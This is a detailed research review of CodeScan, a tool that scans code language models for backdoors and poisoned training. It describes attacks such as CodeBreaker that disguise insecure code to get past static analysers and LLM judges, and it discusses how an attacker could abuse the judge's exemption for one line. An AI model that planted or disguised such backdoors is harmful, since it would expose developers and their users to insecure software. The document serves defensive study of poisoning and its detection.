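Statements that span several lines could cause similar trouble. Programmers often put each argument of a long function call on its own line, so no single line is a complete statement. The 60-token limit can also cut off the last line of a generation. A scanner could avoid both problems by parsing complete statements instead of lines.

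*Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) also groups programs by structure, but uses the groups for training. It samples several programs for one task and uses the most common structure as a stand-in for the correct answer. If a program can't be parsed, the method compares its text with that of other programs using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The headers `with open("index.html") as f:` and `with open("order.html") as f:` share seven of nine distinct tokens if a file name counts as one, which gives a similarity of 0.78. A similar fallback would keep the Flask headers together, but it would need its own threshold.

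The software would show how CodeScan handles such lines, but it does not seem to be public yet. Yan and colleagues promise to release it after an internal review.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Yan and colleagues tested how much CodeScan depends on its settings by changing one at a time and counting how many planted targets it recovered from the correct first token.

| Setting | Default | Values tested | Effect on recovery |
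|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy limit, as a share of the maximum | 0.85 | 0.75 to 0.95 | Little |
| Required ratio of largest to second cluster | 2 | 1 to 3 | Little |
| Size the largest cluster must exceed | 5 | 1 to 9 | Little |
| Tokens generated per prompt | 60 | 20 to 100 | Large drop at 20, stable from 60 |

The drop at 20 tokens occurs because the model has too little room to finish a long target. At a required ratio of 1, the largest cluster always satisfies the condition, so CodeScan keeps it whenever it has more than five members and hardly ever uses the entropy limit or follows two clusters. Recovery still barely changed, which suggests that one structure clearly dominates after the correct first token and that CodeScan doesn't need the entropy limit or a second cluster for most of these attacks.

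The test provides little evidence about the thousands of other tokens that a full scan tries. Looser settings would pass more harmless code to the analyser, which would then take longer and could raise more false alarms. Measuring this would require full scans of clean models at different settings.

### Scanning with another model's vocabulary

A company that offers a code model online might not publish the model's vocabulary. CodeScan can still scan such a model because it adds each candidate to the prompt as text, so the candidates can come from any list. Yan and colleagues scanned three attacked models with each of three vocabularies and detected the attack in all nine combinations. The table gives the scanning time in minutes.

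| Attacked model | CodeLlama vocabulary | Qwen2.5-Coder vocabulary | StarCoder2 vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, V1, CodeBreaker without a trigger | 50 | 34 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, V3, Covert backdoor | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| StarCoder2, V2, TrojanPuzzle backdoor | 235 | 115 | 68 |

The choice of vocabulary changed the scan time by up to a factor of four, probably because the scan stops as soon as it finds vulnerable code and the useful tokens come earlier in some lists than in others. A model's own vocabulary was not always the fastest. The test covered only three models, and the planted code in these experiments tends to begin with ordinary words such as `with`, `alias` and `flag`, which any vocabulary for code is likely to include, so the test can't rule out problems with less common targets.

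### Does normalisation unify equivalent code?

Normalisation removes differences in names, values and arguments, but semantically equivalent code, meaning code that does the same thing, can also differ in structure. Yan and colleagues therefore overstate the effect of normalisation when they say it unifies semantically equivalent code. No method could unify all equivalent programs, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically.

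Opening a file is a simple example. The planted Flask code uses `with open(…) as f:`, but a programmer could also write `f = open(…)`. In Python's syntax trees, the first is a With node that contains the following lines, and the second is an Assign node that ends on the same line, so replacing names or values can't make them match. The `with` version also closes the file automatically, but both lead to the same unsafe rendering.

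CodeScan did find the second form in a StarCoder2 model that an attacker had trained on the first. Yan and colleagues present this as evidence that it can recover equivalent code with different syntax, but the clustering can't have merged the two forms. More likely, the model had learned to produce the flaw in both ways, and one of the scanned tokens led to enough generations of the `f = open(…)` version to form a cluster. The result is still useful, since it shows that a scan can succeed without reproducing the attacker's exact code, but this one succeeded because the model generalised and the analyser recognised the flaw.

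Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on a CodeLlama model trained to produce the V1 flaw in three forms, all with the same trigger. The simple form began with `with`, and the two CodeBreaker forms began with `alias`. CodeScan found the simple form and one CodeBreaker form but missed the other. Yan and colleagues suggest that competition between the two `alias` forms weakened the signal. If normalisation had unified them, they would have reinforced each other in one large cluster.

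This variety also weakened the attack. With the trigger present and five attempts per prompt, the model produced the simple form for eight prompts and each of the other forms for only two. CodeScan still flagged the model because it needs to recover only one target. An attack that used only structurally varied targets, without the simple form, might evade the scan more easily, but this test did not include one.

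Comparing code by line number has another weakness. If some generations contain an extra statement, such as a log message between two planted lines, every later line moves down by one. CodeScan then compares the log message with planted code and drops those generations from the cluster, even though they contain the same flaw.

### Other ways to compare the structure of code

Researchers have compared programs by structure for decades, often to detect clones. One method is to compute a short string, called a fingerprint, from each syntax tree and look for identical fingerprints. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* does this with complete programs after replacing the names that the programmer chose.

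This would not work for the Flask example. The method replaces names but not constants, so each file name would give a different fingerprint. Even if the file names matched, the unrelated code after the target would make nearly every generation unique. CodeScan can find the shared opening because it compares one line at a time.

Tree edit distance is less strict. It is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into another, so an extra log message adds only a few edits. But two pieces of code separated by a small distance can differ in safety. Adding `verify=False` to `requests.get(url)` takes two edits, one for the argument and one for its value, while turning the `f = open(…)` version of the Flask code into the `with` version takes about four. A scanner that grouped trees within four edits of each other would put the two unsafe Flask versions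 together, but it would also mix safe and unsafe requests. Yan and colleagues use an AST distance too, but only to measure how closely the recovered code matches the planted code.

A data-flow graph records where each value comes from and where the program uses it. In both Flask versions, the contents of a file pass into a Jinja template and then into the page, so both graphs contain the same path. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses such graphs to detect flaws while a model is still writing a program. The method looks for paths from an untrusted source, such as user input, to a sensitive operation, such as running a command. It also looks for known insecure shapes in the graph, which can reveal a problem before the path is complete.

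The path search would miss the shortest form of the Flask example because `render()` receives no data from the visitor. It could find `render(name=name)` if the graph included the part of the prompt where the program reads the name from the request. A scanner based on data flow would therefore have to analyse each prompt together with its continuation.

A program-dependence graph also records which conditions determine whether a statement runs. It does not record the order of statements that don't affect each other, so moving an unrelated line would not change the comparison. Many disguised targets would still look different, because the graph shows the operations that turn `RmFsc2U=` into `False` but not their result.

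The table compares how the methods would treat four pairs of code fragments. The edit counts are approximate and apply to trees that have not been normalised.

| Method | `index.html` and `order.html` | `with open(…)` and `f = open(…)` | `get(url)` with and without `verify=False` | `False` written directly and decoded from `RmFsc2U=` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan's normalised lines | Same | Different | Can be the same | Different |
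| AST fingerprint with names replaced | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Tree edit distance | 1 edit | 4 edits | 2 edits | 10 edits |
| Data-flow or program-dependence graph, ignoring constants | Same | Same path | Different | Different |

None of the methods separates only the third pair, which would be the ideal result. CodeScan appears to be the only backdoor scanner that compares a code model's outputs by structure. The graph search that Chen and colleagues suggest looks for triggers in a model's input instead.

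Structural agreement can also be reduced to a single score. In *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) compare the syntax trees of repeated generations to measure how consistently a model solves a programming task. One version of the score uses only structure, and another also includes names. In the Flask example, a large gap between the two would indicate code with a fixed form and varying names. The score would not identify which lines recur, so a scanner would still need something like CodeScan's clustering to recover the target.

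A more flexible option is to compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network calculates so that similar pieces of code receive similar lists. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses them in CodeTracer, a tool for investigating an attack after someone has reported an insecure completion. A language model first describes the flaw in a standard form and extracts the insecure code. CodeTracer then searches the fine-tuning data for functions with similar embeddings, and a language model is used to check which of them contain the same flaw. Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on the same three flaws and four attacks as Yan and colleagues, plus other attacks.

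CodeTracer can't replace a scanner because it needs the training data and an insecure completion to start from. But CodeScan could perhaps be improved by using embeddings, as CodeTracer's search does. Embeddings might group the `with` and `f = open(…)` versions, which have similar purposes but different syntax trees. They might also group safe and unsafe requests that differ in one argument, so the scanner would still have to examine the code itself.

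## Judging what the recurring code does

CodeScan's clustering groups a harmless list of months as readily as planted code, so structural agreement shows that code recurs but not whether it is dangerous. To determine that, a scanner has to examine what the code does. It can compare the behaviour of the samples with one another, but CodeScan instead compares recurring code with a description of a known flaw.

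### Why no method can compare every pair of programs

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically on all possible inputs. To see why, consider these two functions, where `p()` runs some other program that has no visible effects of its own:

```python
def a():
    return 0

def b():
    p()
    return 0
```

If `p()` eventually stops, both functions return 0 and are equivalent. If `p()` runs forever, `b` never returns. An algorithm that could compare `a` and `b` for every choice of `p` could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

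This result only rules out a method that is right about every program, so a method could still be right about most. The planted Flask code has two lines and no loops, so its behaviour is not hard to work out. Researchers have developed partial tests mainly to estimate how far they can trust model-written code.

### Running programs on the same inputs

The most direct test is to run the programs. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, assume that a model with a sound solution to a problem will produce programs that give the same results each time. Their method works as follows:

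1. Ask the model for ten programs that solve the same problem.
2. Create ten inputs by fuzzing, which here means making random changes to valid inputs.
3. Run every program on every input.
4. Put programs in the same group if their results match on all ten inputs.

The uncertainty score is the sum of pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ over all pairs of groups, where pᵢ is the share of programs in group i and dᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which groups i and j give different outputs. If seven programs form one group, three form another, and the groups differ on four of the ten inputs, the score is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084. If all ten programs agree, it is 0.

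A variant of the score measures only how far the other groups differ from the program shown to the user. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-competition problems, this variant separated correct from incorrect answers with a ROC-AUC of 0.81 to 0.84 for four models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5. An older method, which uses a language model to identify answers that mean the same thing, achieved 0.61 to 0.69.

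The method did less well on BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve several files, random numbers and side effects. Correct programs for the same task can give different outputs, so He and colleagues grouped programs by whether they met conditions in the task's specification instead of requiring identical outputs. The ROC-AUC was still only 0.67.

Running code can also separate programs that look almost the same. *Code-MUE* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares a function that finds the largest number in a list with one that finds the smallest. The two can differ in a single comparison sign, and CodeBERT embeddings place them in the same cluster. A scanner that grouped code by embeddings could make the same mistake. Code-MUE instead builds a graph linking programs that behave alike. The entropy calculated from this graph is low when most of the programs belong to one tightly linked group. Across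 eight models and four kinds of programming task, the strongest correlation between this entropy and correctness was −0.98.

### Reasoning about all inputs at once

Testing two programs on ten inputs can miss a difference that appears only on other inputs. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) includes a problem that asks for the number of passengers older than 60. Suppose one program checks `age > 60` and another checks `age >= 60`. Their counts differ only if a passenger is exactly 60, and randomly chosen inputs may not include one.

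Symbolic execution deals with this by treating the age as an unknown. It records the conditions under which a program takes each path, then searches for an age at which the two programs behave differently, which here would be 60.

Because program equivalence is undecidable in general, Sharma and David explore each program only to a limited depth and spend at most ten seconds on each pair. If they find no diverging input in that time, they treat the programs as equivalent. Programs that are hard to analyse can therefore be grouped together by default. Each invalid program gets its own group.

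They sampled five programs per problem. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on easy problems, the uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.56 with correctness. The text-based method they had adapted had a correlation of −0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They also used the score to decide when a model should withhold its answer. These decisions were right 81% of the time, compared with 37% when they relied on the model's own probabilities.

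Symbolic execution is expensive, however. Ren and colleagues consider it too slow, or too closely tied to one programming language, for general use.

### Why comparing behaviour is hard to use in a scan

None of these three studies tested its method on backdoored models. The methods measure whether code is likely to be correct, and a backdoored model may write the same insecure code very consistently.

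Two methods that do address backdoors sound similar but do not run the code either. Sahoo (2025), in *The Double Life of Code World Models*, has the model predict the execution traces (the steps taken when code runs) of several equivalent versions of a program, and treats inconsistent predictions as a warning. Initial tests produced many false positives. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) protects models that write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. It compares the model's next-token predictions for the full prompt with those for the functional requirements alone, and gives less weight to the full prompt when the two diverge. This defends a model in use but does not analyse what the finished code does.

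To compare behaviour, a scanner would first have to run its samples. CodeScan's samples are at most 60 tokens long and continue a prompt of 256 tokens, so both the beginning and the end of the program may be missing. The planted Flask code stops with an error unless a tester imports Jinja, creates the template file and simulates a browser request. The method of He and colleagues groups programs that fail with the same error, so 20 fragments with the same missing import would appear to agree perfectly. Under Sharma and David's rule, 20 fragments that broke off mid-statement would appear not to agree at all.

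The scanner's samples also lack common inputs, because its prompts come from different programs, whereas the uncertainty methods draw all their samples for one problem. A profile page and an order page, for example, take different inputs and should give different outputs. Agreement among 20 samples from a single prompt would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because a clean model also tends to repeat itself on the same prompt.

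Running complete programs on the same inputs might still not reveal the flaw. Both versions of the Flask code produce the same page for a visitor called Cleo, and they differ only when the name contains a character such as `<` or `&`, which one version fails to escape. A disabled certificate check makes no difference until the program connects to a server with a bad certificate. Binding to all network interfaces matters only when another machine tries to connect. A tester would have to create each of these situations deliberately, which requires knowing which flaw to look for.

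Checking whether the copies behave alike would not settle the matter anyway, because every copy of the month list behaves identically and the list would pass this test as easily as it passes the structural one.

### Static analysers and disguised code

Vulnerability analysis checks only whether the code contains a particular flaw, so it should immediately rule out the month list. The person running the scan has already chosen a flaw to select the clean prompts, so the check requires no additional knowledge of the attack.

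A static analyser answers it with fixed rules, without running the code. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, the paper that introduced CodeBreaker, sorted such rules for 247 flaws into three types. The flaws in the main CodeScan experiments include one of each:

- **Data-flow analysis (V1)** follows values through a program, for example from the Jinja library to the web page.
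- **Constant analysis (V2)** checks for a particular fixed value, such as `False` in `verify=False`.
- **String matching (V3)** searches for particular text, such as a network address.

A small rewrite can defeat such a rule. The analyser may not detect Jinja if the program imports it under another name, or may not detect the constant `False` if the program computes it instead of writing it out.

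To measure the effect, Yan, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite insecure code for 15 flaws, producing 50 versions for each flaw. They kept only versions that passed Semgrep, Bandit and Snyk Code, so CodeQL and SonarCloud, which they did not use for selection, provide a fairer test. CodeQL missed 94% of the versions on average, ranging from 62% to 100% depending on the flaw. SonarCloud missed at least 94% for every flaw it had a rule for.

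These results date from 2024, and the companies behind the analysers may have improved their rules since. But an attacker can test new disguises against the new rules before publishing poisoned code. Yan and colleagues conclude that static analysis is enough for a scanner if the attacker used Simple, Covert or TrojanPuzzle, but not if the attacker used CodeBreaker. The person running the scan does not know which attack to expect, so the researchers use a language model as the vulnerability analyser.

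### Language models as judges

A language model can often work out what an unfamiliar expression does even if nobody has written a rule for it. In CodeScan, GPT-5 mini receives the code reconstructed from each cluster and judges whether it contains the flaw being investigated. CodeScan flags the scanned model if the answer is yes for any cluster.

Attackers can try to deceive this kind of judge too. CodeBreaker has a second stage that disguises code from GPT-4, which requires larger changes. Yan, Wang and colleagues score the similarity between the syntax trees of the original and disguised code, where 1 means identical. Across the 15 flaws, the average similarity was 0.76 for code disguised from static analysers and 0.46 for code disguised from GPT-4. The disguises also worked on models that were not used to create them. Of 30 disguised flaws, a Llama-3 model with 70 billion parameters missed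 29 and Gemini Advanced missed 25.

People may not catch the code either. In the same study, ten programmers used a model with a CodeBreaker backdoor to build a small web application. All ten, including six with security experience, left the insecure code in their programs, although some edited it slightly. The researchers had not told them to look for flaws, so the result is better evidence of how people use coding assistants than of how well they can review code.

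Yan and colleagues built a benchmark to find out whether newer language models are better judges. It covers the same 15 flaws, with ten samples of each disguised to evade static analysers and ten to evade GPT-4, 300 in total. They asked each judge to list up to three flaws without a hint, and separately named the flaw and asked whether the code contained it. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the judge found the planted flaw.

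| Judge | Disguised from static analysers, flaw not named | Disguised from static analysers, flaw named | Disguised from GPT-4, flaw not named | Disguised from GPT-4, flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 67% | 12% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 99% | 89% | 100% |

GPT-4 scored low on the samples disguised from it, as expected, because the attack had used GPT-4's verdicts to refine them. More importantly, the newer models detected nearly all of the disguised samples.

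Every judge did better when the question named the flaw, and much better for some flaws. Without that hint, GPT-5 mini recognised V1 in only four of the ten samples disguised to evade static analysers, and GPT-5.4 recognised V3 in only three of ten. Both recognised all ten when told which flaw to look for. CodeScan always names the flaw, and with that information GPT-5 mini judged all 60 samples of V1, V2 and V3 correctly.

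CodeScan doesn't depend on a commercial judge. Yan and colleagues replaced GPT-5 mini with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model they ran on their own hardware, and rescanned a small set of attacked models. The scanner still detected the attacks but took about three times as long per token. Every method in an earlier comparison had detected these attacks, so they were probably among the easier ones.

### What the benchmark leaves out

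All 300 samples contain a flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. A judge that always answered "yes" would score 100% when the question named the flaw. A more informative test would pair each insecure sample with a secure version of the same code. The choice of score would still matter, as the title of a paper on paired benchmarks suggests, *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026).

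GPT-4 raised many false alarms. Yan, Wang and colleagues gave it 20 harmless snippets that used `eval()`, a Python function that runs text as code, for tasks such as adding two numbers. GPT-4 called all 20 vulnerable. It also flagged 13 of 20 harmless snippets that decoded a string from base64, which represents data as ordinary letters and digits. Disguised attacks often use these techniques, so a judge may score well on disguised code partly because the disguise looks suspicious. The researchers did not repeat this test with the GPT-5 models.

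A low error rate can still be a problem, because a scan may use the judge many times. Suppose a clean model produces 500 harmless clusters and the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 39%.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, made mistakes in three cases from the CodeScan experiments. In one, the generated code contained `INADDR - ANY - N - N`. GPT-5 mini read this as a single name, `INADDR_ANY_N_N`, and reported V3. No such constant exists, although `INADDR_ANY` does and stands for all network interfaces. Python would read the expression as a subtraction involving three undefined variables, `INADDR`, `ANY` and `N`, so the program would fail before opening a connection. In the other two cases, the judge mistook harmless or incomplete code for the flaw because the two looked superficially alike.

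A scanner could catch some of these errors by checking that the code is valid before consulting the judge. A syntax check would not catch the `INADDR` example, because Python can parse the subtraction. The scanner would also have to check that the variables are defined, which is difficult in a fragment that may depend on missing parts of the program.

### Code disguised with GPT-5

The benchmark tests new judges on code disguised with an older model. An attacker could use a newer model too, so Yan and colleagues ran CodeBreaker's disguising procedure on V1 with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4. The resulting six lines of code assemble the name of the Jinja library from scattered characters, then fill in a template with a name supplied by a visitor. Without naming the flaw, the researchers asked several models to report the most important confirmed vulnerability, if there was one.

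| Judge | Code | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | Template injection |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Disguised | No vulnerability |
| GPT-5-nano | Disguised | Code injection through a dynamic import |
| GPT-5 mini | Disguised | Template injection |

Yan and colleagues count all three answers about the disguised code as failures. The failure is clearest for GPT-5-nano, which reacted to how the code loads the library and missed the unsafe rendering.

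The verdict on GPT-5 mini is more debatable, because its answer, template injection, was the same one GPT-5 had given for the original code. Strictly speaking, both were wrong. In template injection, an attacker's text becomes part of the template itself, and the server may run it as code. Here the template comes from a file, and the visitor's name only fills a gap in it, so the real danger is cross-site scripting in the browser. But if template injection is the wrong answer, GPT-5 had already failed on the undisguised code, so the disguise cannot have caused the mistake. GPT-5 mini did identify the dangerous step, which is passing visitor input to the template.

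GPT-5.6-sol's answer is also ambiguous. According to Yan and colleagues, the model correctly described in its reasoning what the disguised code did, but did not classify it as a confirmed vulnerability. The disguise had therefore not prevented it from understanding the code. The answer might have been different if the question had been less strict, or if it had named cross-site scripting, as CodeScan's normal question would. Yan and colleagues report no answer from GPT-5.6-sol about the original code, so we can't tell whether the disguise made any difference.

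They then trained a CodeLlama model to write the disguised code when a trigger was present. They believed they had no judge strong enough to recognise the flaw, so they tested only the part of CodeScan that recovers code. They gave it the correct first token, `s`, inspected the output by hand, and found that CodeScan had recovered the planted pattern.

This is good evidence that the clustering can work on a heavily disguised target, at least in one model. It does not show that CodeScan would have detected the attack, because in a real scan nobody supplies the first token, and CodeScan raises an alarm only if the judge identifies the flaw. If GPT-5 mini had not flagged the recovered code as vulnerable, the scanner would have moved on to the next token and might have passed the model as clean.

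Saving every recovered cluster, including those the judge rejects, would let a stronger judge examine them later without another scan. The list could be long because it would also include harmless repetition, such as the months of the year.

### The exception for V3

Sometimes the judge correctly identifies vulnerable code but wrongly attributes it to an attack. When scanning for V3, Yan and colleagues found that clean models often wrote `s.bind("", 0)` (in correct Python, `s.bind(("", 0))`). The empty string makes the program accept connections on all network interfaces, and the zero lets the operating system choose a free port. This code meets the definition of V3, but clean models have learned it from tutorials and ordinary programs, where it is common.

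Yan and colleagues instructed the judge to ignore `s.bind("", 0)` when looking for V3, because CodeScan would probably have flagged many clean models for it otherwise. Their reported false positive rate for V3 depends on that instruction.

The exception is sound only if the attacker has not planted the same line. The researchers knew this because they had created the attacks themselves, but someone scanning an unfamiliar model would not know it. An attacker who learned of the exception could use the exempted line as the target. The attacker might gain little, since many clean models write the line anyway and a randomly chosen port is harder for an outsider to find. But poisoning could still make the model write the line more often, and CodeScan would ignore it because of the exception.

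It is also difficult to define the exception precisely. In one CodeLlama model with a Simple backdoor, the recovered code that Yan and colleagues accept as the complete target looks like this:

```python
ip_enc = ""
s.bind((ip_enc, port))
```

This code also opens the program to every network interface. It differs from the exempted line only because it stores the empty string in a variable first and uses a port chosen by the program. The judge has to ignore one version and report the other, although both have the flaw. The result again depends partly on how the code is worded, which vulnerability analysis was supposed to prevent. A language model might also excuse planted code that resembles the exempted line.

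Whether a flaw needs such an exception depends on how common it is in ordinary code. V1 appears to be much rarer than binding to all interfaces. In a collection of 432,243 Python files that Yan, Wang and colleagues used as a source of clean training data, 536 called Flask's `render_template` function and only ten contained the unsafe `jinja2.Template().render()`. A model that repeatedly writes the unsafe version in Flask programs is therefore more suspicious than one that binds to all interfaces. For other flaws, somebody would first have to scan several trusted models to learn which insecure patterns are normal.

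## Running the scan and reading its result

A full scan is harder than the tests of its separate parts. CodeScan recovers nearly every planted target when someone supplies the correct first token, and GPT-5 mini recognises the three flaws when the question names them. In practice, the scanner has to find a useful token among tens of thousands and pass over all the harmless code it meets on the way. Yan and colleagues tested this on 111 models with about 7 billion parameters, 84 of them attacked and 27 clean. Each scan looked for one flaw and had a limit of six hours. They compared four methods:

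- **BAIT** flags a model at once if a recovered sequence has a Q-Score above 0.9. Otherwise it continues to the end of the vocabulary or the time limit, then flags the model if the best Q-Score exceeds 0.85.
- **BAIT with the analyser** also asks a language model whether the code that BAIT recovers contains the flaw.
- **The analyser alone** judges the code that the model writes, without first grouping it by structure.
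- **CodeScan** groups the code by structure and sends only recurring code to the analyser.

### Counting detections

Recall ignores flags with the wrong target and compares correct detections only with models that the scanner failed to flag, so the published figures for BAIT are hard to interpret. On V2, its precision is 0.0345 and its recall is 0.50. With 30 attacked models, only one combination fits: BAIT recovered the right target in one model, flagged 28 others for the wrong code and did not flag the last. A recall of 0.50 therefore describes a scanner that found one target in 30. Working backwards in the same way for every flaw gives the following counts:

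| Flaw | Attacked models | Flagged by BAIT | Right target from BAIT | Flagged by CodeScan | Right target from CodeScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 30 | 30 | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| V2 | 30 | 29 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| V3 | 24 | 6 | 3 | 24 | 23 |
| Total | 84 | 65 | 8 | 84 | 81 |

When Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on text models, they instead counted any flag on an attacked model as a success and measured the accuracy of the recovered target separately. BAIT's results on code look much better under that rule. It flagged 65 of the 84 attacked models and 19 of the 27 clean ones, so precision and recall would both be 0.77.

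BAIT's F1 of 0.77 makes it look better than it is, because most of the test models were attacked. A scanner that flagged all 111 models without examining them would have an F1 of 0.86. It is more useful to compare the results for attacked and clean models. BAIT flagged 77% of the attacked models and 70% of the clean ones, so a BAIT alarm is almost no evidence that a code model was attacked.

CodeScan flagged every attacked model and two of the clean ones. For three of the attacked models, it reported code other than the planted flaw. Two of these were the V1 models with a TrojanPuzzle backdoor that left out `render`. The third was a CodeLlama model with triggerless poisoning for V3.

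CodeScan also recovered code much closer to the planted code than BAIT did. Average BLEU scores against the planted code ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for CodeScan, depending on the flaw and the base model, and from 0.01 to 0.46 for BAIT.

### What each part of the scanner contributes

The overall figures that Yan and colleagues publish are not directly comparable across the four methods. For BAIT and CodeScan they pool all the models, while for the other two they average the results of smaller groups. Simple counts avoid the problem:

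| Method | Right target, of 84 attacked models | False alarms, of 27 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 (10%) | 19 (70%) |
| BAIT with the analyser | 18 (21%) | 0 |
| Analyser alone | 77 (92%) | 3 (11%) |
| CodeScan | 81 (96%) | 2 (7%) |

Adding the analyser to BAIT changes how the scanner judges code but not how it searches for it. The false alarms disappear, since a list of months contains no security flaw. The number of correct targets also rises from 8 to 18. BAIT alone stops at the first sequence that scores above 0.9, even if it is harmless. With the analyser, the scanner rejects harmless code and can presumably keep searching until it reaches the planted target.

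However, the analyser can only assess code that BAIT recovers. Even with the correct first token, BAIT recovered only 36 of the 84 targets, so a perfect analyser could not have helped with many more than that. The researchers included ten of this combination's failures in their comparison with trigger inversion. It raised no alarm on any of the ten, because the analyser had turned wrong alarms into missed attacks.

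The largest improvement, from 18 targets to 77, comes from dropping BAIT's search. BAIT forces one shared sequence on all the prompts, while the analyser-only method lets the model use different file names and variables for each prompt and examines the code it writes. Most of CodeScan's advantage over BAIT therefore comes from letting the model write whole pieces of code and checking them for the flaw, rather than from comparing code by structure.

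Grouping by structure yields four more correct targets and one fewer false alarm, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. The gain in speed is clearer. Averaged over the three flaws, a scan of an attacked model took 3,486 seconds (about one hour) with CodeScan and 10,584 seconds (about three hours) with the analyser alone.

### Where the time and money go

CodeScan has the model write 20 pieces of code for each token, so a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce 640,000 pieces. Checking each piece separately for a single flaw would require the analyser to process up to 38 million tokens of code, not counting the accompanying instructions. CodeScan keeps at most three candidates per token, so the analyser checks no more than 96,000. In practice the number should be far smaller, because most tokens lead to code that varies too much to form a group. On a commercial service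 that charges by the token, saving money could matter as much as saving time.

The scanning time also depends on the attack. The table gives averages in minutes for attacked models.

| Flaw | BAIT, all attacks | CodeScan, backdoors | CodeScan, triggerless poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 210 | 49 | 7 |
| V2 | 256 | 116 | 64 |
| V3 | 351 | 102 | 10 |

CodeScan finds triggerless poisoning about three times as fast as backdoors. Models with triggerless poisoning need no trigger, so many starting tokens may lead to the insecure code. For StarCoder2 models poisoned this way for V1, the average scan took less than 18 seconds. A tester could perhaps have caught these models by asking them to continue the clean prompts with no added tokens. Backdoored models are a better test of the token search, because they should write secure code until something in the input makes them produce the insecure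 code.

Scanning a clean model takes longer than these averages. A scan stops as soon as it finds vulnerable code, but if it finds none, it continues until it has tried the whole vocabulary or run out of time. Someone who checks mostly clean models will therefore run far more long scans than short ones.

### How the time limit affects the comparison

Yan and colleagues introduced the six-hour limit because some BAIT scans would otherwise have taken up to 48 hours. The limit is about nine times the longest average scan time that Shen and colleagues reported for models of similar size. However, the scans of code models required more computation, with targets of up to 60 tokens instead of 20 and prompts of 256 tokens.

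If BAIT ran out of time before reaching the correct first token, the researchers supplied that token, which a real user could not do, and kept whichever recovered sequence had the higher Q-Score. Even with this help, BAIT still returned harmless code if it had already found some with a higher score.

The analyser-only method also received the correct first token when time ran out, and this help may have made a large difference. The attacked models form 18 groups when divided by flaw, base model and presence of a trigger. In three of these groups, which contain 14 models in total, the analyser-only scans lasted the full six hours on average. Without the help, the method could have found only 63 correct targets instead of 77, or fewer if models in other groups also ran out of time.

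CodeScan had no such help and still flagged every attacked model within six hours, so its advantage over the analyser alone may be greater than the difference of four targets. The two methods might find nearly the same attacks given unlimited time, but under a deadline the faster one searches more of the vocabulary and so has more chances to find the target.

The six-hour limit also affects the false alarm figures, because harmless code that a scanner would have misjudged after six hours is not counted. Yan and colleagues point out that this favours BAIT, which already had 19 false alarms. It could also favour CodeScan, so CodeScan's two false alarms apply only to scans of at most six hours.

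### How far to trust the figures

The CodeScan team also adapted BAIT to code and ran it themselves. This is normal in the field, but researchers tend to know their own method better than a rival's. However, several of the team's choices favoured BAIT. For example, they lowered its final cut-off from 0.9 to 0.85 after studying its scores on the same attacked models, and gave it the help described above. BAIT's low recovery rate when started from the correct first token also suggests that its problems with code are not just due to an unlucky choice of settings.

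A greater concern is that the scan closely matched the attack. The poisoned examples, the clean training data and the 20 clean prompts for each flaw all came from the dataset that Yan, Wang and colleagues released with CodeBreaker. Shenao Yan and Yuan Hong worked on both CodeBreaker and CodeScan. For V1, the attacker trained the model on Flask programs with an insecure ending, and the scanner used Flask programs from the same collection, cut off just before the ending. A defender would have to collect prompts without knowing what the attacker's examples looked like.

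The choice of prompts could make all the detection rates too optimistic, but it doesn't make the comparison between methods unfair, because every method used the same prompts. A useful further test would take prompts from unrelated repositories, with different coding styles and uses of Flask, and measure how many attacks CodeScan still finds.

The range of models is also narrow. All of them complete Python code, and in nearly all of them the attacker had tampered with the fine-tuning data. The experiments do not show whether CodeScan would find a backdoor planted during pre-training that had survived months of later training. They also do not cover assistants that work through a task in many steps, where the insecure line might appear in a file that the assistant creates on its own.

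Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, warn against drawing conclusions about one kind of model from experiments on another. They reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences and found at least one of nine common pitfalls in every paper. The papers openly discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls they contained. Three of the nine bear on the CodeScan results besides the choice of models:

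- **Labels from a language model.** An automated judge can produce plausible but wrong labels. Yan and colleagues reduce this risk by having human experts compare the recovered code with the planted flaw, so an error by GPT-5 mini cannot turn a wrong target into a correct detection.
- **Data leakage.** A model may have seen the test material during its own training. The CodeBreaker code dates from 2024, so GPT-5 mini could have learned some of the disguised targets. This is unlikely to explain most of its success, because it also recognised V1, V2 and V3 in all 60 disguised samples that the researchers generated for their benchmark.
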